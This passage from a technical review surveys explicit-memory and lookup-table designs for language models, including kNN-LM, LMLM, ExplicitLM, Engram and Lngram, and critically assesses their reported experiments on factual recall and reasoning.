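They then replaced some of the retrieved text with paraphrases of the input, which increased overlap, and the models needed about 3,000 training steps instead of 5,000. Norlund and colleagues had proposed training on passages with similar meaning but different words, to discourage copying. The 2025 results complicate that proposal, since a model that sees too few exact matches may never learn to use the passages at all. But when too few neighbours met a limit, the researchers filled the gap with zeros, so the strictest limits may also have left some models with little retrieved text.

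### Better memory without better reasoning

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested whether kNN-LM's lower perplexity leads to better answers. They added stores to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One store had 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another had 200 million from mathematics textbooks. The table shows the effect of the first store. HotpotQA questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia passages, and GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems.

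| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.63 → 9.74 | 23.2 → 22.5 | 22.7 → 22.5 | 14.8 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.70 → 9.32 | 23.6 → 24.0 | 25.1 → 24.5 | 45.7 → 44.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.72 → 9.29 | 20.6 → 20.6 | 21.0 → 20.8 | 36.3 → 36.5 |

Perplexity fell for every model, but scores on the questions barely moved or got worse. Geng and colleagues conclude that kNN-LM harms reasoning. Most of the drops are under one point, so the table is better evidence that the store doesn't help reasoning than that it harms it. The store did help somewhat with simpler tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

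Their examples show how retrieving the wrong neighbour can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. One question asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The model alone correctly answered Don S. Davis, but with the store it retrieved contexts about *Stargate SG-1* and named another cast member, Michael Shanks. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, it retrieved a sentence containing "supermarket giant Asda" and changed its answer from Tesco to Asda. In both cases the model relied on similar wording that matched only part of the question.

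To find out whether poor retrieval was the whole problem, Geng and colleagues built stores from the test questions, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Llama 3's score rose from 23.6 to 46.4 on Natural Questions and from 25.1 to 49.9 on HotpotQA. Better retrieval therefore helps, but about half the answers were still wrong. Geng and colleagues call this perfect retrieval, which is too strong, because the correct answer still had to compete with the other neighbours, of which there were at least 1,600 in the main experiments.

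The design also makes multi-step answers difficult. kNN-LM adds retrieved tokens to the output probabilities after the last layer has run. If the retrieved token is "Lennon", no layer can use that name to look up a spouse before the model produces its next token. The model could output the name and continue from there, but not if it has to answer directly.

### LMLM: leaving facts out of the loss

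kNN-LM and RETRO add a store to a model that can still memorise facts in its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed the training itself so that the weights have less reason to hold them. Later work calls the design a limited memory language model, or LMLM.

The store is a database of triplets, each with an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769). To build it, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small set of documents. They used these examples to train a smaller model, which then did the same for about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million triplets covering 9.5 million entities.

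The same process inserts a database query into the training text before each fact. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes, in effect, "Napoleon was born on [look up Napoleon, birth date: August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769". Training scores every token except the value that the database returns and the marker that closes the query:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all tokens t except those.

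The model learns when to send a query and how to phrase it, but never has to predict the date that the query returns. It does have to predict the date when it appears again in the sentence, but by then the returned date is already in its context, so copying the date is easier than recalling it.

When the trained model writes a query, a separate program compares it with the stored triplets and returns the value of the closest match. If no triplet is similar enough, the program returns "unknown".

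Zhao and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 124 to 382 million parameters, and compared each with a standard model of the same design trained on the same text without queries. This comparison controls for parameter count and source text, but not for the use of larger models to mark the facts. Perplexity was on average 1.98 points lower with real lookups. For this measurement, the researchers fixed where queries occurred, and the model wrote their contents.

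The next table shows factual precision. FactScore is the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a sentence by supplying a missing fact.

| Model | FactScore: standard | FactScore: LMLM | T-REx: standard | T-REx: LMLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124 million | 10.7 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 2 design, 176 million | 10.1 | 30.6 | 46.3 | 54.1 |
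| GPT-2 design, 355 million | 14.4 | 23.9 | 44.9 | 58.7 |
| Llama 2 design, 382 million | 14.0 | 31.9 | 52.0 | 58.1 |

For comparison, the ordinary Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0 and 60.5. On five tests of general language understanding, LMLM did about as well as the standard models.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds whole passages to the model's input. With the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 design, LMLM scored higher than RAG on FactScore (23.9 to 20.1) but much lower on T-REx (58.7 to 75.8). Zhao and colleagues note that Wikipedia passages often contain the missing word verbatim. The RAG model also had different training data, so the comparison is only rough.

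### What stays in the weights

Zhao and colleagues tested their main claim by switching the database off. The largest LMLM fell from 31.9 to 12.8 on FactScore and from 58.1 to 38.5 on T-REx, below the standard model on both. This is good evidence that the answers came from the database. But the T-REx score was still far from zero, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. Some of the remaining score may also come from sensible guessing, since the words before a gap often limit what can fill it.

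If the weights don't contain a fact, deleting it from the database should make the model forget it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The aim is to make a model forget some of the authors, here 5% of the data, so thoroughly that a statistical test can't distinguish it from a model that never learned about them.

LMLM passed after the researchers deleted the relevant entries from its database, with no further training and no loss of performance on other questions. The best competing method, which retrains the model to avoid the unwanted answers, lost some general performance. However, Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database contained all the invented facts and had GPT-4o mark them in the question set. In real text, the marking process would miss some facts, and the model could memorise those.

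Choosing the right entry remains a weak point. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the model queried the database for the year he joined a club. The database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, but the model still wrote "2013". Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent faulty queries by restricting the model to queries that exist in the database. This reduced the largest model's FactScore from 31.9 to 23.5, perhaps because the database was too small for such a strict rule.

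*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the written query. When the model reaches a fact, it produces a marker, and its internal vector at that point becomes the query. The keys are the vectors the model computed at the same kind of marker throughout the training text, much as in kNN-LM. Unlike in kNN-LM, the store has entries only for facts, and the retrieved text goes into the model's context instead of being mixed into its output.

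Training also teaches the model to choose. Each fact comes with a question that it answers, such as "Who performed *Imagine*?" Let f be the query vector at the fact, q the vector of its own question and qₖ the vectors of all the questions in the training batch. One part of the loss is

−log [exp(f·q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ/τ)],

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is low only if f matches its own question better than the others, for instance "Who performed *Yesterday*?"

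A free-text store can also hold facts that don't fit into triplets. Feldman and colleagues extracted about 240 million entries from Wikipedia alone, compared with 145 million for their own version of the triplet design. Adding web text brought the total to 2.2 billion. The new model had lower perplexity and higher factual precision than both the triplet design and a standard model. With 360 million parameters, it matched OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. These results are strong evidence that a small model can find single facts in a very large store.

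Other recent work builds the store differently. *KARLA* (2026) starts from an existing knowledge base with millions of triplets and generates training examples from it, whereas LMLM extracts its database from the training text. *MLP Memory* (2025) trains a network to imitate kNN-LM's retriever. This shrinks a 40-terabyte store to 4 gigabytes, but it puts the facts back in weights, where they no longer exist as separate entries.

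### ExplicitLM: a readable store inside the network

*ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng et al., 2025) builds the store into the transformer. All layers read from one memory bank of a million entries, each a sequence of up to 16 tokens that converts directly into text. In the default setting, 20% of the entries contain facts from Wikipedia that stay fixed during training, and the model can rewrite the rest.

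Comparing a query with a million keys at every layer would be slow, so retrieval has two stages. In the first, each key combines one half from each of two lists of 1,000, which gives a million possible keys. The model scores only the 2,000 halves and keeps the 16 best combinations. The second stage picks one of these by its similarity to the query. Picking a single entry would normally block the training signal, so the backward pass treats the choice as a weighted mixture of the candidates, which lets the retriever learn together with the rest of the network.

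Yu and colleagues compared the model with a standard transformer on three tasks. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

| Task | Standard, 10,000 | ExplicitLM, 10,000 | Standard, 100,000 | ExplicitLM, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object of a fact | 7.9% | 28.4% | 56.8% | 80.9% |
| Name the relation between two entities | 38.3% | 70.0% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
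| Judge whether a statement is true | 61.7% | 66.0% | 88.9% | 89.8% |

The researchers kept all the test facts out of the training data but included them among the fixed entries, so ExplicitLM could look up facts that the standard model had never seen. This setup shows that ExplicitLM can use its bank, but it doesn't fairly compare two ways of learning the same facts. The standard model still reached 92% on relations, so most of those answers must be predictable without the particular fact. The relation between a person and a city, for instance, is often easy to guess. The first task is more informative, although the standard model's score on it is oddly low. If each question had one correct option and five wrong ones, as the description suggests, random guessing would score 17%, about twice what the standard model achieved with 10,000 examples.

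Yu and colleagues also measured how often the model chose a relevant entry. On the relation task with 100,000 training examples, at least one layer retrieved a relevant entry in 71% of correctly answered questions and 23% of the others. This correlation doesn't show that retrieval led to the correct answers, because some questions may be easier both to answer and to match with an entry.

A stronger test replaced the model's chosen entry with the most relevant one in two layers where retrieval succeeded most often. Accuracy rose by only 2.1 percentage points on average. On the first task, it rose from 79.1% to 81.0% for the model with 100,000 training examples. Nearly a fifth of the answers were still wrong even with the best available entry, so choosing the right fact was not the main obstacle. Geng and colleagues found that kNN-LM also gave wrong answers even when they guaranteed that the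 correct answer was among the neighbours.

### From single facts to chains

Very few of these experiments involve more than one fact.

| Study | Having the fact | Choosing the right fact | Using it in a multi-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues (kNN-LM) | Measured together with choosing, through perplexity | See left | Not measured |
| Borgeaud and colleagues (RETRO) | Measured together with choosing, through perplexity and questions | See left | Not measured |
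| Norlund and colleagues (RETRO) | Measured as overlap with retrieved text | Not separated from copying | Not measured |
| Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (RETRO) | Varied through overlap in training | Not measured separately | Not measured |
| Geng and colleagues (kNN-LM) | Guaranteed in one test | Examined through examples | Measured with HotpotQA |
| Zhao and colleagues (LMLM) | Measured by switching off the database | Measured together with having, through factual precision | Outside the study's scope |
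| Feldman and colleagues (Co-LMLM) | Measured together with choosing, through factual precision | See left | Not measured |
| Yu and colleagues (ExplicitLM) | Guaranteed by the test design | Measured by hit rates and replacement | Not measured |

Explicit memory could help with chains of lookups because a model can read the same entries at every step and needs no second copy of the facts. LMLM can do this in principle, since a returned value becomes part of the text and the next query can include it. In the biography of Itakura, the database returned "Japan U-20 national team", and the model then looked up that team's tournament and received "2017 U-20 World Cup". ExplicitLM could do something similar without writing the intermediate answer, because its early and late layers share one memory bank.

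One sample is not enough to test this, however, and Zhao and colleagues consider RAG better suited to multi-step questions. Researchers could adapt the hard test that Kohli and colleagues gave to looped transformers by putting the reserved facts in the store. Changing the entry for the bridge entity should then change the final answer.

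## Lookup tables inside the model: Engram

The memory bank in ExplicitLM holds readable text, but a transformer can also contain a table of vectors learned in training along with its other weights. In an early design, Product Key Memory (2019), a layer turns the current activation into a query, compares it with a large set of learned keys, and adds the values of the best few matches to the residual stream. Each key combines one half from each of two short lists, which makes the search fast. ExplicitLM searches its million entries the same way. Memory Layers at Scale (2024) applied the approach to larger language models. The model reads only a few entries per token, so the table can grow with little extra computation.

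These layers still have to search for the right entry, and the search can't start until earlier layers have produced the query. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Engram, which avoids the search by computing an entry's address directly from the last two or three tokens of the text. The researchers, from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, argue that standard transformers have no built-in lookup operation, so they use several layers to recognise familiar names and phrases that a table could supply at once.

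### From a phrase to a table row

Suppose the paper's main model, Engram-27B, has reached "Wales" in the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". If each word is one token, the model processes "Wales" as follows.

1. **Normalisation.** Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, so "Wales" and "wales" get the same identifier. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23%, to about 99,000.
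2. **Keys.** The last two identifiers form one key, "of wales", and the last three form another, "princess of wales".
3. **Hashing.** The 99,000 identifiers allow nearly 10 billion pairs and about 10¹⁵ triples, far too many for a table. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns a key into a row number, therefore assigns each key to one of about 2.3 million rows. Some keys have to share a row. To limit the confusion, Engram repeats the lookup with eight hash functions and eight tables for each key length, because two keys that collide in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others.
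4. **Reading.** Engram joins the 16 rows into one vector e of 1,280 numbers.
5. **Gating.** Two learned matrices turn e into a key vector k = W_K e and a value vector v = W_V e. The gate compares k with h, the vector that the residual stream holds at this position:

α = σ(RMSNorm(h)·RMSNorm(k) / √d),

where d is the length of h, RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ keeps the gate between 0 and 1, as in the Neural Data Router.

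6. **Addition.** Engram multiplies v by α, uses a small convolution to mix in the results from a few earlier positions, and adds the total to the residual stream. Attention and the feed-forward layer then run as usual.

The rows don't depend on context. "Of Wales" retrieves the same vector in a sentence about Diana as in one about Welsh rainfall. The gate does, because earlier attention layers have already added information from other positions to h. It is also sensitive to small changes in the angle between h and k. With d = 2,560, and leaving aside learned scaling factors, the number inside σ is about 51 times the cosine of that angle. A cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, a cosine of 0 gives 0.5, and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07. However, the gate multiplies the whole vector by a single number, so it can suppress an unsuitable entry but can't replace it with a better one.

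Fixed addresses also let the computer work out which rows it needs as soon as it has the text, and fetch them from ordinary memory while the first layers run. When Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to two smaller models in this way, the models produced text at most 2.8% more slowly.

### Dividing capacity between experts and tables

A mixture of experts also has many parameters that any given token leaves unused, so experts and tables compete for the same budget. Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters and the number active per token constant, and varied the share ρ of the inactive parameters that went to experts:

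P_experts = ρ P_inactive, P_tables = (1 − ρ) P_inactive.

In models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, the loss followed a U-shaped curve as the tables' share of the inactive parameters increased, and it was lowest at 20–25%. In the larger model, moving about 20% to tables reduced the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. A model with about 60% in tables only matched the pure mixture of experts. Tables can store fixed patterns but can't replace computation that depends on context.

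In another experiment, which measured only loss, the researchers added tables of up to 13 billion parameters to a network of fixed size. The loss kept falling in a regular pattern as the tables grew.

### Two models of equal size

For the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained a mixture of experts, MoE-27B, with 72 routed experts per layer. For Engram-27B, they reduced this to 55 and put the 5.7 billion freed parameters into tables, which the network reads at layers 2 and 15. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active per token, and both trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. A third model, Engram-40B, has larger tables but the same number of active parameters.

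| Benchmark | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about little-known entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
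| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

Engram-27B beat MoE-27B on every benchmark in the paper. Because so many budgets were matched, this is good evidence that the tables improve the model. But the gains are surprising for a store of facts, because Engram-27B scored only 0.2 points higher on PopQA, the most direct test of rare facts, and 5.0 points higher on BBH. Each score comes from a single trained model, so small differences may be noise.

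The gains were larger on long texts. The researchers trained the models for another 5,000 steps on texts of up to 32,768 tokens and tested them on RULER, synthetic tasks in which a model must find or combine items scattered through a long text. A better language model tends to do better on such tasks whatever its architecture, so they also used a version of Engram-27B from step 46,000 of its original training, when its loss equalled that of MoE-27B at step 50,000.

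| RULER task | MoE-27B | Engram-27B, equal loss | Engram-27B, equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one planted item | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| Answer several queries about planted items | 84.2 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Track variables through assignments | 77.0 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| List the most frequent words | 73.0 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| List common words | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Answer questions | 34.5 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

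Cheng and colleagues suggest that the tables handle short local patterns and leave attention free for distant ones. The loss-matched test makes this more plausible, because a better general model can't explain the gains. Variable tracking is the task closest to structured retrieval, since the model has to follow a chain of references. But the test doesn't compare familiar chain lengths with unfamiliar ones, so it doesn't show that the model learned a reusable step. The question-answering scores are too unstable to mean much, because a still earlier version of Engram-27B, from step 41,000, scored 44.0, more than either later version.

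### Whether lookup frees the early layers

Lookup improves reasoning because the model needs fewer layers to identify what a phrase refers to. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of how a language model without a lookup table processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the token "Wales", the activation represents a country in the United Kingdom in the first two layers, the title by layer 4, and Diana herself only at layer 6. If a table supplied the person at layer 2, the layers after it could be used for other computation sooner.

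The Engram paper uses the logit lens to compare the prediction readable at each layer with the model's final prediction. Predictions from the early layers were consistently closer to the final one in the Engram models than in MoE-27B.

They also measured which layers of the two models resemble each other. Let X contain one layer's vectors for a set of inputs. The matrix K = XXᵀ then records how similar each pair of inputs looks at that layer, and a matrix L does the same for a layer of the other model. The similarity of the two layers is

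CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC measures how strongly the two patterns of similarity go together. By this measure, layer 5 of Engram-27B was most like layer 12 or so of MoE-27B.

Both results have simpler explanations. The last two or three tokens often predict the next one fairly well, and a table can supply that prediction at layer 2. An early layer would then look closer to the final output even if the later layers did no more reasoning than before. The similarity measurements used only the last token of each named entity, where a phrase table should help most, so the shift of seven layers may be smaller elsewhere. Neither method shows that the later layers use the depth they supposedly gained.

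The results for different table positions fit the explanation better. In a 12-layer model with a loss of 1.808, adding 1.6 billion parameters of tables at layer 2 reduced the loss to 1.770. The benefit shrank as the researchers moved the tables to later layers, presumably because the network has already done the recognition itself by then. Layer 1 was also worse than layer 2, probably because the gate needs at least one round of attention to judge the context. Splitting the tables between layers 2 and 6 gave the lowest loss, 1.768.

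### Switching the memory off

Cheng and colleagues then removed the tables' output from the trained model and left everything else unchanged. The model kept 29–44% of its scores on factual benchmarks, and TriviaQA fell the most. On reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer, it kept 81–93%.

This causal intervention shows that many factual answers depend on the tables, but it doesn't measure how much the tables improve factual recall. When a model has tables from the start, training puts little pressure on it to store the same facts elsewhere. Removing the tables can therefore eliminate most of its recall, even though MoE-27B, which has none, does nearly as well as the intact model on PopQA.

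The intervention is also weak evidence about reasoning, because the rest of the network had never run without the tables. The researchers warn that this mismatch alone could disrupt complex tasks, so they concentrated on the two extremes, factual knowledge and reading comprehension.

### What a surface key can retrieve

Engram looks up an entry by its key, which is one part of structured retrieval, but the key is a string of neighbouring tokens, not a meaning or a role. So "Princess of Wales" and "the wife of the Prince of Wales" lead to different three-token entries, although they can refer to the same person.

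The limits are clearest in a two-step question such as "Who was the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" At the word "Imagine", the three-token key is "performer of imagine". If that phrase was common in training, its row could point straight to John Lennon, but this stored association would not help the model find the performer of any other song. The second step is harder because "John Lennon" doesn't appear in the text, so no address leads to his entry. The tables at layer 15 can't help, because their addresses come from the same tokens as those at layer 2. Unless the model first writes out Lennon's name, it has to find his spouse using its ordinary weights, where the second lookup can fail as it did in the transformers that Wang and colleagues studied.

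A row can also supply a guess that is usually right for a phrase but wrong in the case at hand. Benchmark scores could rise whether the model makes more of these guesses or fewer. WinoGrande gives some evidence, because it uses pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change of wording changes the answer, and its designers filtered out many questions that can be answered from word associations. Engram-27B scored 67.8 and MoE-27B 67.6, one of the smallest gains in the paper. The benchmark is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result gives no sign that the tables help when familiar wording is misleading.

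Tables can also make memorisation easier. *Forking* (2026) reports that models with n-gram memory (tables addressed by short token sequences) suddenly start to overfit when they train on the same data repeatedly. The study isolates the effect in a minimal transformer, then looks for it in a 12-layer model with Engram and other DeepSeek components. One plausible cause is that a rare three-token sequence may occur in only one training document. The table rows for that sequence can then store how the document continues, which lowers the training loss on the next pass without helping with new text.

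### Lngram: keys from hidden states

A different kind of key could remove some of these limits. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia et al., 2026) replaces the token strings with codes that the model learns from its own activations.

At each position, a learned matrix turns the activation into a list of numbers. Lngram records a 1 for each positive number and a 0 for the rest, then divides the bits into groups of four. Each group forms a symbol from 0 to 15, so the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 give 1 + 0 + 4 + 8 = 13. The key for a group is its symbols at the last two or three positions. With three positions there are only 16³ = 4,096 possible keys per group, so every key can have its own row. If the last three symbols are 5, 2 and 13, the row number within the group is 5 + 2 × 16 + 13 × 16² = 3,365.

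Turning numbers into bits blocks the training signal, as choosing a single entry does in ExplicitLM. Zheng and colleagues found that the usual workaround, which ignores the threshold when it computes gradients, failed to converge. Instead, they compare the row that the model would read if bit j were 1, E⁽¹⁾, with the row for 0, E⁽⁰⁾:

∂L/∂zⱼ ≈ λτ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) g·(E⁽¹⁾ − E⁽⁰⁾).

Here zⱼ is the number that determines the bit, pⱼ = σ(τzⱼ), g is the gradient at the retrieved vector, and λ and τ are constants. The update therefore moves zⱼ towards the bit value whose row would reduce the loss.

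Learned codes could make retrieval more structured, because activations already include information from the context. Two phrases with the same meaning could get the same code. If an earlier layer identified the performer as John Lennon, a later table could in principle use that result as its key, which Engram can't do. The experiments don't test either possibility.

They do compare the designs at a scale of 2 billion parameters and 35 billion training tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

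| Benchmark | Mixture of experts | With Engram | With Lngram | With Lngram, one layer fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 43.9 | 44.2 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| MMLU | 24.4 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 23.0 |
| SciQ | 68.3 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| WinoGrande | 52.7 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 54.4 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 68.4 | 69.3 | 67.4 |
| Average | 51.5 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 52.1 |

The MMLU scores are uninformative because guessing among four options gets 25%. On the other four benchmarks, Lngram beat Engram by about half a point on average. The models with lookup tables also used slightly more active parameters than the plain mixture-of-experts model.

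The model in the last column is a more direct test of the claim about saved depth than layer similarity is. It has 23 layers instead of 24, and fewer parameters in total and per token than the plain mixture of experts, yet its average was higher. Lookup can apparently replace one layer. The similarity measurements for Lngram suggested a gain of two to three layers through much of the middle of the network, so such measurements may overstate how many layers a designer could remove.

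Lngram's advantage shrank with more training, from about 1.5 points after 35 billion tokens to 0.5 after 140 billion on the four benchmarks common to both experiments. This may be because the ordinary weights had time to learn the same patterns. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 35 billion tokens, the average gain across six benchmarks was 1.0 point. A successor, *Lngram v2* (2026), is designed to make the learned codes interpretable.

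### Adding memory to a finished model

Training a large model with tables from the start is expensive, so some researchers add them to an existing model. Zheng and colleagues added Lngram to a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained only the new part on driving data. The model's score on one driving exam rose from 50.6% to 55.7%, but its average on five general benchmarks fell from 72.6% to 67.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that average less, to 69.6%. The original weights had not changed, so the new memory must have interfered with unrelated questions. A well-trained gate should prevent this.

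In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such interference in scientific reasoning. They attached Engram to two Qwen models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and tested them on laboratory protocols in biology and on molecules in chemistry. The table gives percentages, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | With Engram | Qwen3-8B | With Engram |
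|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors in a protocol | 56 ± 0.7 | 56 ± 0.9 | 60 ± 0.6 | 61 ± 0.7 |
| Put steps in order | 22 ± 1.4 | 22 ± 1.0 | 39 ± 0.7 | 43 ± 0.6 |
| Answer questions about a protocol | 46 ± 0.6 | 53 ± 1.0 | 60 ± 0.6 | 60 ± 0.5 |
| Edit a molecule | 27 ± 7.3 | 31 ± 6.4 | 43 ± 7.4 | 43 ± 11.1 |
| Improve a molecule's properties | 23 ± 3.2 | 31 ± 4.5 | 13 ± 2.6 | 19 ± 3.9 |
| Understand a molecule's structure | 63 ± 3.6 | 56 ± 5.2 | 52 ± 4.3 | 53 ± 4.2 |

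Memory clearly helped one model answer protocol questions and the other put steps in order. Most other differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the apparent drop in understanding molecules is also uncertain. There was a larger drop when the researchers combined Engram with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Qwen3-8B answered 60% of protocol questions correctly with LoRA alone and 39% with both.

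Bi and colleagues also grouped the questions by how the original model had failed on them. On questions it had answered inconsistently, memory raised scores by about 2 points in biology and lowered them by about 4 in chemistry. On chemistry questions where the model's reasoning steps had been wrong, memory raised scores by 4.7 points in one comparison. Bi and colleagues suggest that a retrieved entry can either repair a missing association or introduce a misleading shortcut, but the scores don't show that shortcuts caused the losses.

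As a remedy, they built a router that switches the memory on or off for each question and sets how strongly it acts at each layer. It did better than a router that switched the memory on equally often but at random, so the choice of questions mattered. However, they tuned the router's rules separately for each task and model, and some of its gains over the best fixed setting were as small as one point.

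These results are consistent with the comparison between MoE-27B and Engram-27B, because a finished model has already learned to recognise phrases in its early layers, so adding tables can't free those layers in the same way. The best position for the tables also varied by task. Late layers worked best for finding errors and middle layers for protocol questions, whereas layer 2 worked best in models trained with Engram from the start.

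### Lookup tables in released models

DeepSeek adopted Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team had described a similar layer in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next the month before. The table draws on the developers' reports, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), and on *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which analyses both models.

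| | Engram-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in tables | 5.7 billion | 196 billion | 51 billion |
| Other parameters | 21 billion | 552 billion | 125 billion |
| Layers with tables | 2 and 15 | 2 and 15 | 2 |
| Key lengths in tokens | 2 and 3 | 2, 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Rows per token at each such layer | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| Token normalisation | Yes | Yes | No |
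| Convolution after the gate | Yes | No | Yes |

Tables hold about 27% of the inactive parameters in the DeepSeek model and 30% in the Qwen model, slightly more than the 20–25% that worked best in the small experiments. DeepSeek dropped the convolution because its benefit did not justify the added complexity. Both companies also changed the gate to take the square root of the number inside σ, keeping its sign, which makes large matches and mismatches less extreme.

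Both models perform well for their size, but their overall scores can't show what the tables contribute, because each developer also changed the attention mechanism and other components. When the Qwen team varied only the size of the tables, larger tables kept lowering the loss, but accuracy on benchmarks levelled off. When the team split a fixed parameter budget between the tables and the rest of the model, the split with the lowest loss did not have the highest accuracy. Some of what large tables store therefore helps to predict text without helping to solve tasks, which weakens the case for judging them by loss alone.

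Chen and colleagues tested the finished models with every table entry set to zero. DeepSeek's accuracy on PopQA fell from 52.4% to 15.6%, and Qwen's from 39.6% to about 27%. DeepSeek's answers remained well formed but gave the wrong facts. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known subjects, DeepSeek lost only 14 of its 83 points, a much smaller share than Engram-27B had lost. The larger model seems to store many common facts in its other weights and to depend on the tables mainly for rare ones.

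A model's mathematical skill can improve through changes to the rest of the network alone. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* describes a reinforcement learning run on mathematics problems in which the tables stayed frozen and the average reward rose from 0.51 to 0.78 over 80 steps.

The gates in the released models are also somewhat selective. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one of DeepSeek's gates was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". With its full tables, the model correctly answered Anthony Burgess. With a heavily compressed copy, it answered Ellen Gilchrist, a different author. The rest of the network was evidently enough to produce a writer's name, but which writer it named depended on the tables.

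The same entry can also have very different effects in different sentences. Chen and colleagues found that the sum of the squared gates for the phrase "a good" was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". To check whether the gates pick out useful lookups, they compressed the tables and then restored some precision to 41% of the lookups. Choosing the lookups mainly by their gates recovered 96% of the PopQA accuracy that restoring all of them would have. Choosing at random recovered 41%, and choosing the most frequent phrases recovered 34%. The gates therefore mark the entries that matter for an answer. A harder test would use familiar phrases that point to the wrong fact and check whether the gates close.

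## Whether training data and supervision can do the same job

Lookup tables, loops, gates and modules all change the network. A rival view is that an ordinary transformer learns structured retrieval without such changes if shortcuts fail on its training data, or if training scores the right outputs. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) provides the most direct support. It found signs of the same abstract mechanism in standard transformers, altered transformers and networks without attention when they were trained on varied data.

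### Abstract roles in a pretrained language model

Their study builds on a discovery in Llama3-70B, an open language model with no special relational layers. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave it two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, made from random tokens. The model then had to complete a third example, and it did so correctly 95% of the time. They identified three groups of attention heads that do the work:

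- In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the tokens of an example and record whether the last one plays role A or role B.
- In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the roles in the complete examples to predict which role comes next.
- In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token with that role in the unfinished example and output it.

The first group does roughly what the Abstractor does by design, and the last performs structured retrieval by role.

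To test this account, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "dog, cat, dog" and "cat, dog, dog". Both end in "dog", but it plays role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying activations from one context into the other pushed the model towards the other rule's answer. Removing the most important heads of any group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while removing other heads from the same layers had little effect until almost none were left. Each test used only 20 prompts. The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the first two groups of heads still carried some information about the particular tokens.

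These results don't explain why the mechanism formed. Llama's enormous and varied training text could have helped, but so could features of the transformer itself, such as comparing queries with keys and keeping the values separate.

### Varying the training data

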